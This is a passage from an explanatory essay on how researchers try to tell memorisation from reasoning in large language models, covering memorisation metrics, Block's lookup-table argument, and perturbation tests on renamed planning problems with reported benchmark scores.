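# Memorisation and reasoning in large language models, and why telling them apart may get harder

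## Why a correct answer does not show how it was reached

Large language models, the text-producing programs behind systems such as ChatGPT and Claude, now answer exam questions, write software and prove theorems. When a model gives a correct answer, it may have worked the answer out, recalled it from its training text, or adapted something similar. The answer alone does not show which of these happened, and researchers disagree about how much of the models' success each explains.

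This difficulty is older than language models. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, illustrated it in a 2023 column for Communications of the ACM with a job-interview question that asks why manhole covers are round. (The usual answer is that a round cover cannot fall through its own hole.) The first candidates to hear the question had to analyse it, so an interviewer could learn something from their answers. Candidates now study collections of interview questions beforehand, so a good answer mostly shows that they prepared, even if it matches the original answer word for word. Kambhampati added that it gets harder to tell whether people or machines have reasoned or memorised as the "question banks" they train on grow. For a language model, that bank includes a large part of what people have put online.

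### How developers train a language model

A language model is trained on a very large body of text, such as web pages, articles, books and program code. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model is trained to predict each token from the ones before it. The model is a long calculation whose result depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion of them. At each position the calculation gives a probability for every possible next token, written p_θ(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}), where θ stands for the parameters. Training changes θ in small steps to lower the sum of −log p_θ(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}) over the whole text, which makes the tokens that people wrote more probable. To answer a question, the trained model chooses a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

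That formula does not specify how the network should arrive at a prediction. If "17 × 24 =" precedes "408" in a line of training text, a network could predict the answer well by storing the line, by blending similar sums, or by learning a procedure for multiplication, and the formula would score all three the same way. Storage in a model is also less exact than in a database. In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, Kambhampati (2024) stresses that models rebuild text word by word from probabilities, so they cannot guarantee to reproduce even a passage from their training text, and they readily mix one passage with another. He calls this approximate retrieval, and in his view it explains both the models' apparent creativity and their tendency to invent facts.

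Developers then train the model further on chosen tasks. Some of this training teaches it to follow instructions and give answers that human raters prefer. For mathematics and programming, the important later stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which *If generative AI is the answer, what is the question?* (2025) defines as tuning a model to maximise an unambiguous signal that its output is correct. The signal can come from an answer checker, a compiler or a proof checker. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the procedure as generating several attempts, evaluating them, and making the successful ones more probable.

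The Chinese company DeepSeek used this method for its model R1. Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam (2025), in *(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?*, explain that each attempt consisted of intermediate text followed by a marked final answer, and that the score depended only on the final answer. Developers call models trained this way reasoning models, and they call the intermediate text a chain of thought. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) notes a dispute over whether this training makes the models more than next-token predictors. The training score cannot settle the dispute, because it rewards a correct answer however the model reached it.

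### What a score leaves open

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare models. The score is usually the percentage of questions a model gets right. A held-out test is one for which developers kept the questions, and close equivalents, out of the training data. Contamination occurs when the training data includes test questions or their equivalents. A benchmark reaches saturation when leading models score so high that it no longer separates them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of its flagship model, claims saturation on several benchmarks, including a score of 98% on the hardest tier of the mathematics test FrontierMath.

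Models can reach the same benchmark score by recalling very different shares of the answers. Suppose a model recalls the answers to a share m of the questions and solves each of the rest with probability g. Its expected score is m + (1 − m)g. A score of 80% fits a model that recalls 80% of the answers and can solve nothing else (m = 0.8, g = 0), one that recalls nothing and solves 80% of the questions (m = 0, g = 0.8), or one that recalls 60% and solves half of the rest (m = 0.6, g = 0.5). On new questions of the same kind and difficulty, their expected scores would be 0%, 80% and 50%. Real models will not divide so neatly, because approximate retrieval falls somewhere between recall and solving. But forecasting performance on new problems requires some knowledge of g, which the benchmark score does not provide.

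*Molecular Déjà Vu* (2026) tested whether frontier models, the most capable at the time, reproduce published values for molecular properties digit for digit. Claude Opus 5 did so more than 50% of the time on each of two standard datasets, FreeSolv and ESOL. A model that estimated a property from a molecule's structure would often come close to the published value but seldom match its last digit, so this many exact matches point to recall. A chemist who looked only at the error rate could have taken them for excellent predictions.

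In the same experiments, only a few models reproduced published values from another dataset, QM7, and only at settings that made them write more intermediate text. The mechanism is unknown, but if extra text can help a model recall a number, a long chain of thought before an answer is weak evidence that the model worked the answer out.

Recall can be useful. Someone who wants the solubility of a compound that has already been measured is better off with the recalled figure than with an estimate. But a model cannot recall a measurement that nobody has made. A score achieved through recall therefore predicts little about how the model will do on unmeasured compounds, and much less than a score achieved through a general method.

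Some researchers think the question matters less than this suggests. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) quotes Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, who finds it more productive to discuss what the models can do than why they can do it. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute partly agrees, noting that biologists use AlphaFold, Google's program for predicting protein structures, even though nobody understands the statistical associations it relies on. She still wants models to be right for the right reasons, so that people can trust them in fields where nobody can readily verify the result. Bubeck's view seems reasonable where a proof checker or software tests will catch the errors, but it is less helpful to someone deciding whether to rely on an answer that no one will check.

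### Two accounts of what the models do

On one account, language models mostly retrieve and interpolate. Kambhampati wrote in 2024 that he had found no compelling reason to believe that they reason or plan in the normal sense. He had been testing them on planning problems since 2022, and GPT-4's results fell steeply when his group disguised the names in familiar problems. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI series of puzzle benchmarks, held a similar view. In February 2024 he described language models as a big curve fitted to a very large dataset, in a statement reproduced on the software developer Simon Willison's blog (2024). Chollet argued that such a curve is useful for known tasks but fails when a task requires adapting to something new. A forum post, *François Chollet on the limitations of LLMs in reasoning*, records a qualification that turned out to matter. He said models could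 not adapt to novelty, at least until someone used them inside a search loop or let them adjust while they worked on a problem. Both men thought the models had uses, and Kambhampati recommended having them generate candidate solutions for a separate, reliable program to check.

Defenders of the rival account argue that "retrieval" understates what the models compute. They concede that models memorise a great deal, but point out that next-word prediction is the training target and doesn't determine how a model meets it. Learning a real procedure is sometimes the best way to do so. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues found that a tiny network trained on a form of addition had learned an exact algorithm for it, which shows that such learning is possible but not that it happens in commercial language models. Defenders of this account also reject the choice between true reasoning and blind memorisation,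 since people too rely on remembered strategies and can catch balls without solving equations. They think it is more useful to ask how well a system's learned shortcuts work on unfamiliar problems. A model that makes mistakes when writing out a thousand moves of a puzzle may still be able to write a short program that solves it, and that should count as evidence of some grasp of the problem. Bubeck goes further than most. He told Quanta Magazine that "the model is reasoning like a human would", referring to the system behind OpenAI's May 2026 solution to a well-known open problem in geometry.

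People who think language models reason and people who think they mostly memorise agree that models store a great deal, and that what they store can help with problems that were not in their training data. They disagree about how different a problem can be from the stored material before a model fails. Experiments can settle at least part of this disagreement.

### How the two sceptics' views have moved

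Kambhampati has revised his estimate of what models can do more than his explanation of how they do it. By 2025 he and his colleagues had tested two early reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, and reported that they were clearly better at planning problems than earlier models but still failed on larger instances. They attributed the improvement to training on checkable tasks, which they described as a way of "compiling reasoning into retrieval". A verifier uses a sound procedure to pick out the model's successful attempts, and training makes the model more likely to produce similar attempts straight away. This requires at least some of the model's attempts at a problem to succeed, because otherwise the verifier has nothing to select. They wrote that "the jury is still out" on whether reasoning models had moved beyond approximate retrieval.

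According to Quanta Magazine, he still held in July 2026 that reasoning models perform approximate retrieval, which he now places between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. Asked about OpenAI's geometry result, he answered, "We are in wondrous times." He presents the retrieval account as a working hypothesis, but it is hard to test from outside the companies because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish their reasoning models' raw chains of thought. Researchers the magazine interviewed acknowledged that negative findings on smaller, open models may not carry over to the newest commercial ones. Bubeck goes further, claiming that prominent negative results from Apple researchers in 2025 reflected a training quirk that models from GPT-5.5 onwards no longer have. He works for OpenAI, which sells those models, and he also said that it would be interesting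 to revisit the results.

Chollet's view has shifted further. In his original benchmark, ARC-AGI-1, the solver must infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid, with a different rule for every puzzle. GPT-4o scored 5% on it in 2024. That December, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on puzzles outside the public set, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. In a statement that Willison reproduced, Chollet called this a "novel task adaptation ability never seen before in the GPT-family models". Weeks later he wrote that passing the test meant a system had something that "isn't pure memorized skill", though Willison (2025) records him adding that a pass is little evidence of how intelligent the system is.

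This was not quite a reversal, because Chollet had already allowed for systems that adapt while they work, and The Decoder reports that he credited the progress to this adaptation. He remained unimpressed by training on ever more text, writing in *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* (2025) that it "has plateaued on true generalization".

By January 2026, Chollet and his colleagues at ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the ARC benchmarks, had taken a position between the two accounts. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) accept that reasoning models can adapt to tasks somewhat removed from what they know, provided that the underlying model has broad knowledge of the field, but they argue that human reasoning does not depend on knowledge in that way. They also found signs that their own puzzles had entered the training data. Gemini 3 Deep Think, a Google model, received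 a puzzle as bare grids of numbers and wrote about the numbers as colours, using the ARC colour code, which the prompt did not mention. They could not determine how much this familiarity raised its score.

The organisation's latest benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small interactive games without instructions, all of which people can solve. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a September 2026 analysis that Chollet reviewed before publication, reports that the model scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only its own written notes, and 99.9% when the test software also preserved its hidden working state between moves. In the second set-up, Astra needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels, although ARC Prize had expected models to keep needing more moves than people to learn a new game. The organisation calls the result "meaningful progress towards generalization"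 but declines to call it general intelligence, and notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. These figures are hard to reconcile with Chollet's 2024 description of a curve that fails on anything new. His 2026 claim, that how well models reason depends on how much they know about the field, is harder to test, because the models now know something about almost every field a tester might ask about.

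This leaves open whether a test can separate answers a model worked out from those it recalled or adapted, and whether such tests will become harder to build and interpret as models and their training data grow.

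## What memorisation and reasoning mean, and what lies between them

Testing whether a model recalled an answer or worked it out requires definitions of memorisation and reasoning, and researchers use several of each. Some definitions of memorisation cover only word-for-word copying, while others cover any answer that depends on stored material. Definitions of reasoning differ even more, and the same program can count as reasoning under one but not another.

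### Three strengths of memorisation

A model memorises when it produces an answer by recalling training material that contained it, exactly or nearly so. The narrowest version of this is verbatim reproduction. A researcher takes a passage from the training text, splits it into an opening p and a continuation s, and checks how probable the model makes the continuation after it receives the opening. That probability is the product of the probabilities of the continuation's tokens:

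P(s | p) = P(t₁ | p) × P(t₂ | p, t₁) × P(t₃ | p, t₁, t₂) × …

If the product exceeds a chosen threshold, the researcher counts the passage as memorised.

This test takes little compute, but it can count a continuation as memorised when it is only a common phrase. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, give the example of a passage that opens "The murder was committed by" and continues "John Doe". A model may give that continuation a high probability simply because John Doe is a common placeholder name. They therefore also require P(s | p) / P(s) to be large, where P(s) is the continuation's average probability after openings picked at random from the training text. Suppose a model gives a continuation a probability of 0.6 after its real opening. If the average after random openings is 0.3, the ratio is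 only 2 and the continuation is just a common phrase. If the average is one in a million, the ratio is 600,000 and the model has evidently learned to associate the continuation with that opening.

For the largest OPT and Llama models tested, between 55% and 90% of the training passages that passed the verbatim test failed this extra condition. That matters in disputes over copyright or leaked personal data, where the question is whether a model has stored a particular document. It matters less for judging whether a model worked out an exam answer, because reproducing a stored stock phrase is still recall.

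Counterfactual memorisation measures how much worse a model does on an item when its developers leave that item out of training. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define it for a training document x as

mem(x) = E[M(A(S), x) | x ∈ S] − E[M(A(S), x) | x ∉ S]

Here S is a training set sampled from a larger collection, A is the training procedure, and A(S) is the resulting model. M is the model's score on x, measured as the share of the document's tokens it predicts correctly, and E is an average over many training sets. If models that saw a document predict 90% of its tokens and models that did not see it predict 30%, the document scores 0.6. With 90% and 88%, it scores 0.02, because a model can do almost as well without having seen it.

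Zhang and colleagues estimated these averages by training 400 small models on each of three text collections. Each model received a random quarter of the documents, so about 100 models had seen any given document and about 300 had not. In a collection of news pages, an announcement in all capitals scored 0.65 and a story about a suspended Texas student scored 0.28. A formulaic notice about stock options scored only 0.04, because the collection held many nearly identical notices.

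That last result points to a weakness in the measure. If a text occurs many times in the training data, removing one copy changes little, so a famous poem could score close to zero even if the model can recite all of it. A researcher could instead remove every copy, then every close paraphrase, then every text that teaches the same thing. By the last step, though, the experiment would be measuring generalisation, which is success on cases that were not in the training data. Memorisation in this sense comes in degrees, depending on how little training data has to be removed to spoil the answer.

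The measure also takes a lot of compute, and nobody is likely to retrain a frontier model hundreds of times to calculate it. Tiwari and colleagues had to retrain a small model once for each of the 50 passages they checked. Their ratio, which needs less compute, had a correlation of 0.71 with the counterfactual score, so it is a usable but rough substitute.

Approximate retrieval is the loosest of the three. It means producing an answer by blending or adapting stored material that resembles the question, as when a student remembers a solved exercise about two trains and puts in the numbers for two boats. "Resembles" is vague enough to cover both a model that puts a stored sentence into the past tense and one that combines three published proofs into a fourth. Unless someone says beforehand how much adaptation still counts as retrieval, any success can be called approximate retrieval. Kambhampati's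 tests with disguised names gave the term some definite meaning, because they made stored material harder to match without changing the planning problems.

### Pattern matching

Pattern matching means answering from learned regularities in the form that questions take, without working through the particular case. *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (2025) defines this more precisely using functional equivalence. Two input fragments are functionally equivalent if swapping one for the other doesn't change the output in the contexts where both appear in the training data.

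A model trained on grocery orders and their totals can learn to substitute "a dozen eggs" for "12 eggs" if the totals agree in every pair of orders that differ only in that phrase. It can then price "a dozen eggs and a loaf" after seeing only "12 eggs and a loaf", and it needs no arithmetic to do so. This is real generalisation, because the order is new, but substitution can't price an order with 13 eggs if no order in the training data contained 13 eggs or anything equivalent. The paper uses the term "coverage" for the region that a model can reach by substitution. It treats other kinds of generalisation separately, including those that use a property of an operation, such as the fact that two numbers have the same sum in either order.

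### Rival definitions of reasoning

Reasoning, in a broad sense, is reaching an answer through intermediate steps that depend on the particular case. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov et al., 2026) narrows this to a kind of search. Starting from an input x, a system moves through states s₁ = f₁(x), s₂ = f₂(s₁) and so on, choosing each operation f based on its current state. It stops at the first state s that passes a test, H(x, s), of whether the answer has been found. The essential feature is that neither the steps nor their number is fixed in advance. Someone looking for lost keys searches this way, choosing the next room based on what they saw in the last one and stopping when they find the keys.

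They place two other ways of getting a right answer below reasoning. They define memorisation, the lowest, as near-exact reproduction that survives only small changes of wording. "Comprehension" sits between memorisation and reasoning, and relies on learned associations that survive paraphrase but involve no step-by-step search. This is close to pattern matching. One of their examples is a multiple-choice question about Sammy, who wants to go where the people are. A model can pick the right option, "populated areas", just by associating it with "where the people are".

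Which of these categories a question belongs to can depend on what the model has seen in training. Nwadike and colleagues compare a model that has seen three school mathematics problems of a certain type with one that has seen 10,000. The first model may need reasoning to solve the next problem, while the second may need only comprehension. If the second model can solve unseen problems from the same benchmark but not from related benchmarks, this is shallow generalisation. Their own example of a question that requires reasoning may not require it of every model, since the question comes from a public benchmark and could have appeared in a model's training data.

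Written intermediate text is also important to their definition. A language model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, and they cite theoretical results suggesting that a model with this fixed depth cannot solve problems that need ever more steps as the input grows. Writing down a partial result and reading it back gives the model more steps. They accept that reasoning could in principle happen without being written down, and that written steps may misrepresent how the model got its answer.

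François Chollet's 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* defines intelligence, a wider notion than reasoning, as how efficiently a system learns new skills. By this definition, a system is more intelligent the less built-in knowledge and practice it needs, and the more the new tasks differ from those it has practised. This is why each of his puzzles has a new rule.

The two approaches classify a car's navigation program differently. The program searches for a route, chooses each step according to what it has found so far, and stops when it reaches the destination, so it counts as reasoning under Nwadike and colleagues' definition. By Chollet's standard it shows almost no intelligence, because its programmers supplied the skill and it will never learn another. If a person sees three examples of an unfamiliar puzzle and grasps the rule at once, Chollet's standard rates that very highly.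 Nwadike and colleagues class an immediate grasp without a chain of steps as comprehension rather than reasoning, and compare it to what Descartes called intuition, as opposed to deduction.

Nanda and colleagues' small network, which learned an exact algorithm for a form of addition, is a harder case. It showed "grokking" in training, meaning that its accuracy on unseen cases jumped long after it had mastered its training examples. Nwadike and colleagues class grokking as comprehension, but most people would probably hesitate to describe a network that carries out an exact algorithm in the same terms as one that links "people" with "populated areas". The network would also get little credit under Chollet's standard, but for a different reason, because it needed so much training to learn one narrow skill.

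Requiring a variable stopping point also has an odd consequence. Adding two ten-digit numbers column by column always takes ten steps, so on a strict reading it is not reasoning. The same procedure does qualify if the numbers can be of any length, because the stopping point then depends on the input. The broader definition, which requires only that the steps depend on the case, avoids this and seems better for most purposes. The narrower one is more useful for asking what a model can do without writing anything down.

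### What adding ten-digit numbers can show

Addition is a good test case because the number of possible questions is known. There are 9 × 10⁹ ten-digit numbers, so there are 8.1 × 10¹⁹ ordered pairs of them. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, or 1.5 × 10¹³. Even if every token had been a different sum of two ten-digit numbers, the training text would have covered fewer than one pair in five million. If a model had only a stored table of those sums, the chance that the table contained even one of 100 random sums would be about 1 in 50,000.

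The table would not fit into the model either. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues estimated in *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) that small GPT-style models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, the largest Llama 3.1 could hold about 1.5 × 10¹² bits, whereas a table of all the sums would need more than 10²¹. So if a model gets random ten-digit sums right without a calculator, it isn't looking them up. The sums have to be random because a round pair, such as one billion plus two billion, could well appear in the training text.

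This leaves open what the model does instead. It might use the school method, which needs only a table of 200 entries (100 pairs of digits, each with or without a carried 1) and a rule for moving from column to column. Or it might use a shortcut. Suppose the model uses only the three columns to the right of a column to decide whether to carry a 1 into it. If the digits in each of those three columns add up to 9, the correct carry depends on columns further to the right, but the model always carries nothing.

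With random digits, this shortcut gives a wrong total only about three times in 1,000, so a tester who tried 100 random sums would find no errors nearly three times out of four. But the shortcut fails on 5,555,555,555 + 4,444,444,445, where a 1 carried from the last column passes through every other column to give 10,000,000,000. Someone who suspected this shortcut could expose it with that one question, but other testers would have to keep trying random sums until one failed, or examine the model's internal calculation.

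### Block's look-up machine

The philosopher Ned Block imagined a complete table for conversation rather than addition. *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) argues against the idea that a machine is intelligent if it can respond sensibly to whatever anyone types to it. Alan Turing's test works in roughly this way, by asking whether a judge can tell a machine's typed replies from a person's. Block pointed out that two parties can type only finitely many conversations in an hour. A very large team could in principle list all those in which one side responds sensibly, perhaps by imagining what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.

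A judge types a sentence, and the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types out the second sentence. When the judge replies, the machine does the same with the stored conversations that begin with those three sentences. It would respond sensibly to anything, yet Block held that it had "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers had thought of every clever remark it made. He compared it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, and who looks like a genius to anyone who doesn't know his method.

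Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) discusses his machine, now often called Blockhead, because critics suspect that language models work in a similar way. His argument implies that a finite list of correct benchmark answers cannot by itself prove reasoning, because a table could contain the same answers. Human-like pauses would not prove it either, because a table could store a delay with each reply. McDermott (2013) notes in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* that a convincing table would have to do this, since a person takes longer over a division than over an easy sum.

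Block himself raised the obvious objection that nobody could build such a table. He estimated that an hour's conversation would require about 10¹⁵⁰⁰ entries, far more than there are particles in the universe. Even a table with one response for every possible 100-word conversation in a 10,000-word vocabulary would have 10⁴⁰⁰ entries, according to *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026).

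Block answered that this did not matter to his argument, because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and a logically possible machine is enough to refute such a claim. He also considered amending the definition, so that intelligence means responding sensibly without an explosive growth in the resources needed. He said that anyone who adopts this definition concedes his point, because it sets a condition on what happens inside the machine. He seems right about the definition. But the physical limit is useful to someone testing an actual language model, because it lets them rule out a pure lookup table by asking questions from a large enough range.

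People disagree about how much follows from showing that a system is not a lookup table. Scott Aaronson's *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) describes an argument that critics have made against lookup-table thought experiments, which is that if a compact program could hold a conversation, we could explain its compactness only by supposing that it contained abstract concepts and abilities to learn and reason. Aaronson finds the argument extremely interesting but doesn't take a position on it. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* makes compactness part of a score, which is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different responses divided by the number of bits the system occupies. Under this definition, larger tables score worse. A table with m entries of b bits each scores log₂ m / (mb), which is about 0.001 for 1,000 entries of 10 bits and about 0.000001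 for a million entries of 20 bits.

A compact program need not reason, however. Block suggested that a smaller machine might get by with a limited store of conversations and a "bag of tricks" of the kind Joseph Weizenbaum had used in the 1960s. Weizenbaum's program imitated a psychiatrist by picking out words such as "father" and returning a stock question about them. It used pattern matching, took about 200 lines of code, and fooled people in short conversations. A language model is far more capable, but the storage argument cannot rule out that it uses a very large bag of tricks, which would be neither a lookup table nor reasoning.

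Other philosophers have questioned whether Block's machine shows what he thought it did. Hanoch Ben-Yami, in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues that the machine's use of language would reveal its lack of intelligence without anyone looking inside. McDermott imagines automatically transforming a program that models a human mind until all its responses are in a table. No programmer has had to think up the replies, and he sees no reason to deny the table any mental states we would have granted the original program. Kambhampati's description of training as "compiling reasoning into retrieval" raises a similar question about language models. But whatever status the compiled answers have, they cover only the cases that went into them, which is what matters to someone with a new problem.

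### Whether memory and reasoning exclude each other

To multiply 347 by 286 on paper, a person recalls a method learned at school and nine products from the times tables, and applies them to two numbers they may never have seen together. Almost everything they use comes from memory, but this is also reasoning in the broad sense, because the steps depend on the particular numbers. It is therefore a mistake to assume that a model must be doing one or the other. Most interesting answers will involve both, so it is more useful to ask which parts the model recalled and whether it combined them correctly for the case at hand.

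A neural network that can memorise arbitrary data can still generalise. About ten years ago, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that successful image-recognition networks could memorise completely random labels. The same kinds of network generalised well when they learned from the true labels. Earlier machine-learning theory gave a reason to expect that such networks would not generalise. As the blog essay *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* explains, a curve flexible enough to pass through every data point will often swing wildly between the points and predict new ones badly.

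The essay gives two reasons why memorising can be harmless or even helpful. First, a network may learn the general trend and store unusual cases as local exceptions, so that it still applies the trend to new cases far from any exception. Researchers call this benign overfitting. Second, storing exceptions can protect a rule. A network that memorises penguins separately does not have to change what it has learned about other birds to account for them. The essay reports that controlled studies have found similar effects in language models, but it does not claim that models always generalise as people would hope.

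Human experts also depend heavily on stored patterns when they reason. In a 1973 experiment, William Chase and Herbert Simon showed chess players a board for five seconds and asked them to set up the position again. A master did far better than weaker players when the position came from a real game, but not when the pieces were placed at random. Chess masters have learned a great many arrangements that occur in actual play, rather than having better memories in general. Recognising these arrangements helps them see which moves deserve thought.

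The comparison with people helps the case for reasoning in language models only up to a point. Block noted that someone with an extraordinary memory could carry on a brilliant philosophical conversation by reciting lines that philosophers had prepared, so people too can produce the results of reasoning without reasoning. We rarely worry about this because so few people could do it. Kambhampati observes that a language model, unlike a person, has no "life on the side" to limit how much it prepares for a test. An unusual question that a human candidate is unlikely to have studied may well be in a model's training data. A correct answer is therefore weaker evidence of reasoning from the model than from the person, even if both rely on memory in much the same way.

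### Whether the process matters if the answers are right

Someone might accept all this and still agree with Bubeck that it is more productive to discuss what models can do than why they can do it. If a buyer knew every task a model would be given and its success rate on each, a theory of how it succeeds would add nothing to the decision.

Jeremy Howard, who helped to develop an early method of training language models in 2018, accepted much of this on the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk in March 2026. He said that for a great many tasks it makes no difference whether a model is intelligent or only seems to be, as long as the task stays within the range where it seems intelligent. Models type about 90% of his new code. But he argued that this range has limits, and that what a model is really doing determines where they are. In his research he goes past those limits several times a day,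 and a model that had seemed extremely clever then fails to understand basic premises.

Howard thinks that models can combine stored ideas in an enormous number of ways but cannot do well beyond the range of those combinations. His example was a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. Anthropic's Claude wrote one without access to the source code of existing compilers, but Howard pointed out that the widely used compiler LLVM must have been in its training data many times over. By his account, Claude's compiler also repeated a design choice that LLVM's creator, Chris Lattner, now considers a mistake and that no other compiler shares. A shared mistake is good evidence of copying, because independent engineers are less likely to arrive at the same bad idea than the same good one. It is weaker evidence of how Claude produced the rest of a working compiler.

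One objection to his general claim is that "outside the training data" may have no clear meaning until a model fails. If "inside" covers everything people have written and every way of combining it, very little may be left outside. Calling a failure "outside" after it has happened doesn't explain it. An account of what a model is doing is useful if it predicts failures that nobody has yet observed. Some failures may also have a more ordinary cause, such as a user not giving the model background that a colleague would already have.

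A tester who knew which method a model was using for addition would know which sums to try next. Suppose a test contains only sums that were in the training data and involve no long runs of carrying. A stored table, the three-column shortcut and the full school method would all score 100%. On new sums, the table would almost always fail, the shortcut would fail when there were long runs of carrying, and the full method would keep working until the numbers became too long for the model to keep track of.

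## Altering familiar problems to see whether the answer follows

Testers seldom know whether a model memorised an answer or reasoned its way to it, and they can rarely search a commercial model's training data. They can still run a perturbation test, in which they alter a problem that probably appeared in the training data and check whether the model's answer changes as it should.

In an old riddle, two fathers and two sons catch three fish and take one each. The solution is that they are a grandfather, his son and his grandson, so there are only three people. A tester could replace the men with mothers and daughters and the fish with oranges. The problem would be the same, so the answer should still be three generations of one family. Or the tester could change only the number of fish, from three to four. Then there is no puzzle, because four people can take one fish each, and anyone who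 works from the question should notice this.

| What the tester changes | What happens to the answer | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Wording only | It stays right | The model did not depend on the exact words. This counts against verbatim recall but not against pattern matching. |
| Wording only | It becomes wrong | The model depended on the familiar words, or the new words are harder to read. |
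| Meaning | It changes to the new right answer | The answer depends on the particular case, as it would if the model had reasoned. |
| Meaning | It stays the same and is now wrong | The model recalled the old answer or matched the form of the question. |

None of these inferences is certain. People post variants of well-known puzzles online, so the altered version may also be in the training data. A wrong answer unrelated to the original answer may only be a slip. Many studies report only how far scores fall after an alteration, and that figure combines slips with answers that look like recall.

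### Renamed planning problems

The best-known early tests of this kind came from Kambhampati's group. Their benchmark *PlanBench* (2022) includes Blocksworld, a simple setting in which a hand rearranges blocks on a table. The hand moves one block at a time, and it cannot move a block that has another on top or put a block down on one that is already covered. The model has to write a plan, a list of moves that turns one arrangement into another.

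In the disguised version, Mystery Blocksworld, the moves have names such as "attack", "feast", "succumb" and "overcome". In a prompt from *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), attacking an object requires "province", "planet" and "harmony" to be true, and makes "pain" true. This is the rule for picking up a block. The block must have nothing on top of it and be on the table, the hand must be empty, and afterwards the hand holds the block. The prompt gives every rule, so anyone can turn a plan for one version into a plan for the other by swapping the words.

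Before late 2024, language models solved at most a few percent of the disguised problems, and none when random strings replaced the words. OpenAI's o1-preview was the first to do much better. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) reports that the model solved 97.8% of the 600 original problems, 52.8% of the disguised ones and 37.3% of those with random strings.

Other researchers altered different things. In 2023, Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues changed the rules of familiar tasks, for example by having models add in base 9, where 45 + 36 makes 82 instead of 81. GPT-4 did much worse under the unfamiliar rules, though usually better than chance. GSM-Symbolic, which Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple released in 2024, turned 100 school mathematics problems into templates and filled them with new names and numbers. Scores fell when only the numbers changed, and fell further when the researchers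 added a remark that had no bearing on the answer. (Another approach is to write entirely new questions in the style of an old benchmark.)

One objection to the renaming tests is that they make a problem harder to read as well as less familiar. A person, too, would struggle to follow a plan whose steps had been renamed "attack" and "feast". A model can also fail an altered problem for reasons unrelated to planning. When the group gave a disguised problem to Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, a safety filter blocked the reply and rated the probability of dangerous content as medium.

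Renaming the actions makes no difference to a conventional planning program, which treats "attack" and "pick up" as interchangeable labels, so the logic of the problem is unchanged. But the renamed problem may still be harder for a system that learned to plan from ordinary language, where names carry useful information. To address this objection, Wu and colleagues checked separately whether the models had understood each changed rule.

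### What later models score on renamed problems

Some later models do almost as well on the original benchmark's disguised problems as on its ordinary ones. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), Gemini 3 Flash solved about 97% of the problems in four PlanBench sets, two of them disguised, without any planning aid. Its scores on the four sets had a standard deviation of one percentage point, so it must have scored close to 97% on the disguised blocks too. GPT-5.4 did much worse on its own than with the paper's planning system, so not every recent model does this well unaided. PlanBench has also been public for years, and a model could now have trained on its disguised problems.

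Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, avoided that problem by generating 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight settings. The new tasks are also much harder. PlanBench's main blocks problems have at most five blocks, while some of the new ones have 477 and need plans of more than 1,000 steps. The researchers ran every task twice, once with meaningful names and once with random strings, and used a separate program to check each plan.

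| Model | Solved with ordinary names (of 360) | Solved with random strings (of 360) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |

The best of the three conventional planners run for comparison solved 234 tasks. Every language model that solved any tasks did worse when the names were replaced with random strings, so familiar names clearly still help. But Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer, which is hard to explain if it depended on matching familiar words.

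Gemini could have recognised the renamed puzzles. Corrêa and colleagues looked at the reasoning text that comes with its answers and found that it often identified four of the eight settings from their structure alone. One of these was Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes around a grid. It never identified the other four. If recognition explained Gemini's success, renaming should have lowered its score much more in the settings it did not recognise. The drop was the same in both groups, at seven tasks, from 104 to 97 where it recognised the setting and from 141 to 134 where it did not. A model may recognise a puzzle without its reasoning text showing it, and all eight settings come from a public competition, but this is still fairly good evidence against simple recall.

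### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

A tester can also make a problem bigger. A person who knows the school method for adding ten-digit numbers can use it to add twenty-digit numbers, with more effort. If a model solves small cases of a puzzle but fails on all the large ones, it may never have had a general method.

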